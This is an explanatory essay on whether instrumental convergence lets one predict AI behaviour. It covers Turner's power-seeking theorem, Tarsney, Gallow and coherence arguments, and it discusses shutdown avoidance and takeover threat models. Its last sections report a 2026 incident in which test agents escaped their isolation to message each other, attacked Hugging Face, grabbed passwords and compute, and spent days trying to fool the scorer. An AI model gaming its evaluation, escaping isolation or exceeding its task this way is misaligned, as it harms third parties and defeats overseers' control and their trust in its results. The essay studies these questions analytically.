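Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation consists of 100 males and 300 females, who together have 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average six each and the females two. A parent with four sons can then expect 24 grandchildren, while a parent with four daughters can expect eight. Genes that favour sons spread until the numbers are equal and neither sex has an advantage. The argument does not depend on how sex is determined, whether by chromosomes, as in mammals, or by the temperature of the nest, as in crocodiles.

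Because of inheritance, the objective here is the number of descendants a parent leaves. If we assumed instead that evolution maximized the growth of the species, we would wrongly predict mostly females, since a few males can father all the young. The prediction also changes if sons compete only with each other for mates. In some wasps, a mother's sons mate only with her daughters, so extra sons bring her no extra grandchildren. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that she should then produce just enough sons to fertilize their sisters, and such wasps do have far more daughters than sons.

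### The argument for AI

Nobody knows the objective of a future AI system the way people know the objective of chess. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that this may not matter much, because some things are useful for almost any goal. According to this thesis, called instrumental convergence, a capable agent will tend to acquire resources, avoid being shut down and keep its goals from changing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with explorers who find a huge structure of pipes and superconducting cables on another planet. They can't tell what it is for, but they can still infer that some intelligence built it for a purpose.

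Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the further steps that lead from this thesis to a catastrophe: intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, such as human welfare; it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed a default tendency; and an agent with superhuman abilities that wants power would probably get it, at humanity's expense. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine this with the chess argument. They hold that people can foresee that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity without being able to foresee how.

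### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves a version of the claim about resources and shutdown. In its setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible policy for its reward function.

Suppose the agent can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can settle permanently in any of three places. It cares about its average reward over the long run, so it heads for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so going right is best in the other 18.

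The proof relies on a symmetry of the environment. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for one of the three places on the right makes going right best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it, and the other two places provide more such counterparts. The theorem extends this to any two sets of long-run outcomes where the larger contains a copy of the smaller, provided that the two sets don't overlap with the remaining options in certain ways. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

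Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets an average reward of ½, while an agent that can choose among three places gets ¾, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent at the fork that cares only about its next reward has no tendency to go right, because both next steps are equally likely to give a high reward. The theorem also counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid bad power-seeking.

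The larger gap is between optimal policies and trained systems. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and they expect their main conclusions to carry over but do not prove it. A network may also have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with its reward during training. The theorem doesn't cover which policies training finds, so it cannot be used to predict what such a network will do.

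### How much ignorance allows one to predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would still have some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. Such biases can be mild. Suppose one door leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and another to a choice between two coin flips, each with two further outcomes. If the agent values each of the six outcomes at a random number between 0 and 1, it prefers the first door about 59% of the time. This is a real tendency, but predicting that the agent will choose the first door would still be wrong about 41% of the time.

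Gallow does not count power among the convergent goals. He also objects that some definitions of power, such as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, make it trivially true that power is useful.

Tarsney replies with definitions of power that do not mention the agent's own ends. Under one, an agent gains power when it can still bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent could normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose such an expansion of its options. If the new options extend the old ones in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the expansion, and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

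But Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals prefer. In an example with four possible outcomes, an agent can press one of two buttons. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome to have probability ½ and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected value of each button for two agents.

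| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Neither button gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices. Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that could gain almost total control, which would serve nearly any goal, and much less about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

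Another objection is that an agent won't necessarily do what would be useful for one of its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. A million pounds would help most novelists finish their books, but few rob banks to get it. Tarsney's framework partly answers this by including everything the agent cares about in its ranking of outcomes, but it leaves out objections to an action itself, such as a novelist's objection to robbery. Tarsney suggests that, to someone ignorant of the agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This is reasonable for an unknown agent, but developers try to train an aversion to power into their models, so predictions about those models depend on how well the training works.

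The claim about preserving goals is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. Gallow's result instead favors goal preservation. Both can be right if an agent can drop a goal without being irrational but would usually choose to keep it when it compares the consequences in advance.

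### Must a capable agent maximize anything?

Turner and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximizes an expected value. Coherence arguments are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will do so. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade to a fruit it prefers. After three trades it has the fruit it started with and is three pence poorer. Proponents argue that training and competition should remove such weaknesses until only agents that maximize expected utility remain.

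Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes this. The standard theorems assume, among other things, that an agent can rank any two options, and an agent that can't need not lose money. For example, an agent might have no preference between a trip to Oslo and a trip to Rome, even if the Rome trip comes with £10. It might give up Rome and the £10 for Oslo, then give up Oslo for Rome alone, losing £10. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

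Defenders can reply that this rule makes the agent behave more and more as if it had a complete ranking, since each refusal limits its later choices. Even if so, the rule doesn't determine which ranking the agent ends up with or how soon. Tarsney also doubts the coherence arguments, and assumes that instrumental rationality means maximizing expected utility.

Even a successful coherence argument would support few predictions by itself. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function ranks twitching above everything else. To predict an outcome, an observer needs independent evidence of what the system is pursuing.

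### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident pursued

Such evidence is still limited. Training on flawed code changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects, which suggests that a model's aims, if it has any, can shift with further training. An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about whether aims stay stable while models are running.

OpenAI started a test in which tens of thousands of AI agents each had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

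METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* instead repeats an early account that their goal was to steal solutions to the test. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

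For most of those days the agents kept the same aim while changing their methods, as one would expect of an optimizer. A model that optimizes for solving the problem and one that optimizes for passing the scorer behave alike on ordinary tasks, much as the two equations of state for nitrogen agreed at low pressure, but they behaved differently on the impossible tasks.

The agents also sought passwords and computing resources not directly related to their tasks, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Instrumental convergence would also suggest self-preservation, but some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. This is still consistent with a careful version of the thesis, in which survival is useful only if it serves the goal, because some of these agents had concluded that they could no longer succeed at their own tasks. But an observer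 who expected each agent to maximize its own score would not have predicted how much they helped each other.

The agents' restraint was inconsistent. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Yet when one agent proposed emailing a real researcher for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, though they did try to deceive the scorer.

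This evidence is limited because METR inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, largely with the help of other AI models, and did not have time to check the classifications closely. It also studied only agents that had joined the message exchange, a small share of those OpenAI launched. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The incident therefore shows that some models can pursue an unintended aim for days, but not how common this is or whether the same models would pursue that aim elsewhere.

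### What an outcome prediction needs

Someone who knew before the test that the agents were trying to pass the scorer could have predicted that those with impossible tasks would try to cheat. To predict what the agents would do next, that person would also have needed to know what they believed. The agents believed that OpenAI's scorer checked how they obtained their answers, but it did not. An observer who knew how the scorer worked but was unaware of this mistake would have expected them to submit the answers and stop.

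She would also have needed to know what was possible. Even the strongest player cannot beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, because correct play always leads to a draw. METR did not see the agents find a general way to fool the scorer, and many of their runs ended abruptly before the attack had given them anything that would help them do so. Knowing the agents' aim helps predict what they will try, but predicting whether they will succeed requires evidence that they can overcome the obstacles they face. For chess players, that evidence comes from past games. Trends in task length measure a model's ability on tasks that people have set, which is weaker evidence about contests that have never taken place.

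Even a correct prediction is compatible with many outcomes. "Kasparov will win" fits an enormous number of final positions, and "the agents will look for ways to fool the scorer" does not identify Hugging Face as a target. A security team deciding which systems to protect would have to list the routes to the objective, and a strong optimizer may find one that the team missed.

Physical limits, like the one that protects the water tank with the automatic switch, hold regardless of the objective. But a strong optimizer makes the assumptions behind them harder to rely on. A system that gains from flooding the tank has a reason to search for a second pipe that the switch doesn't control, whereas the lithium at Bikini exposed a gap in the designers' assumptions without any such search.
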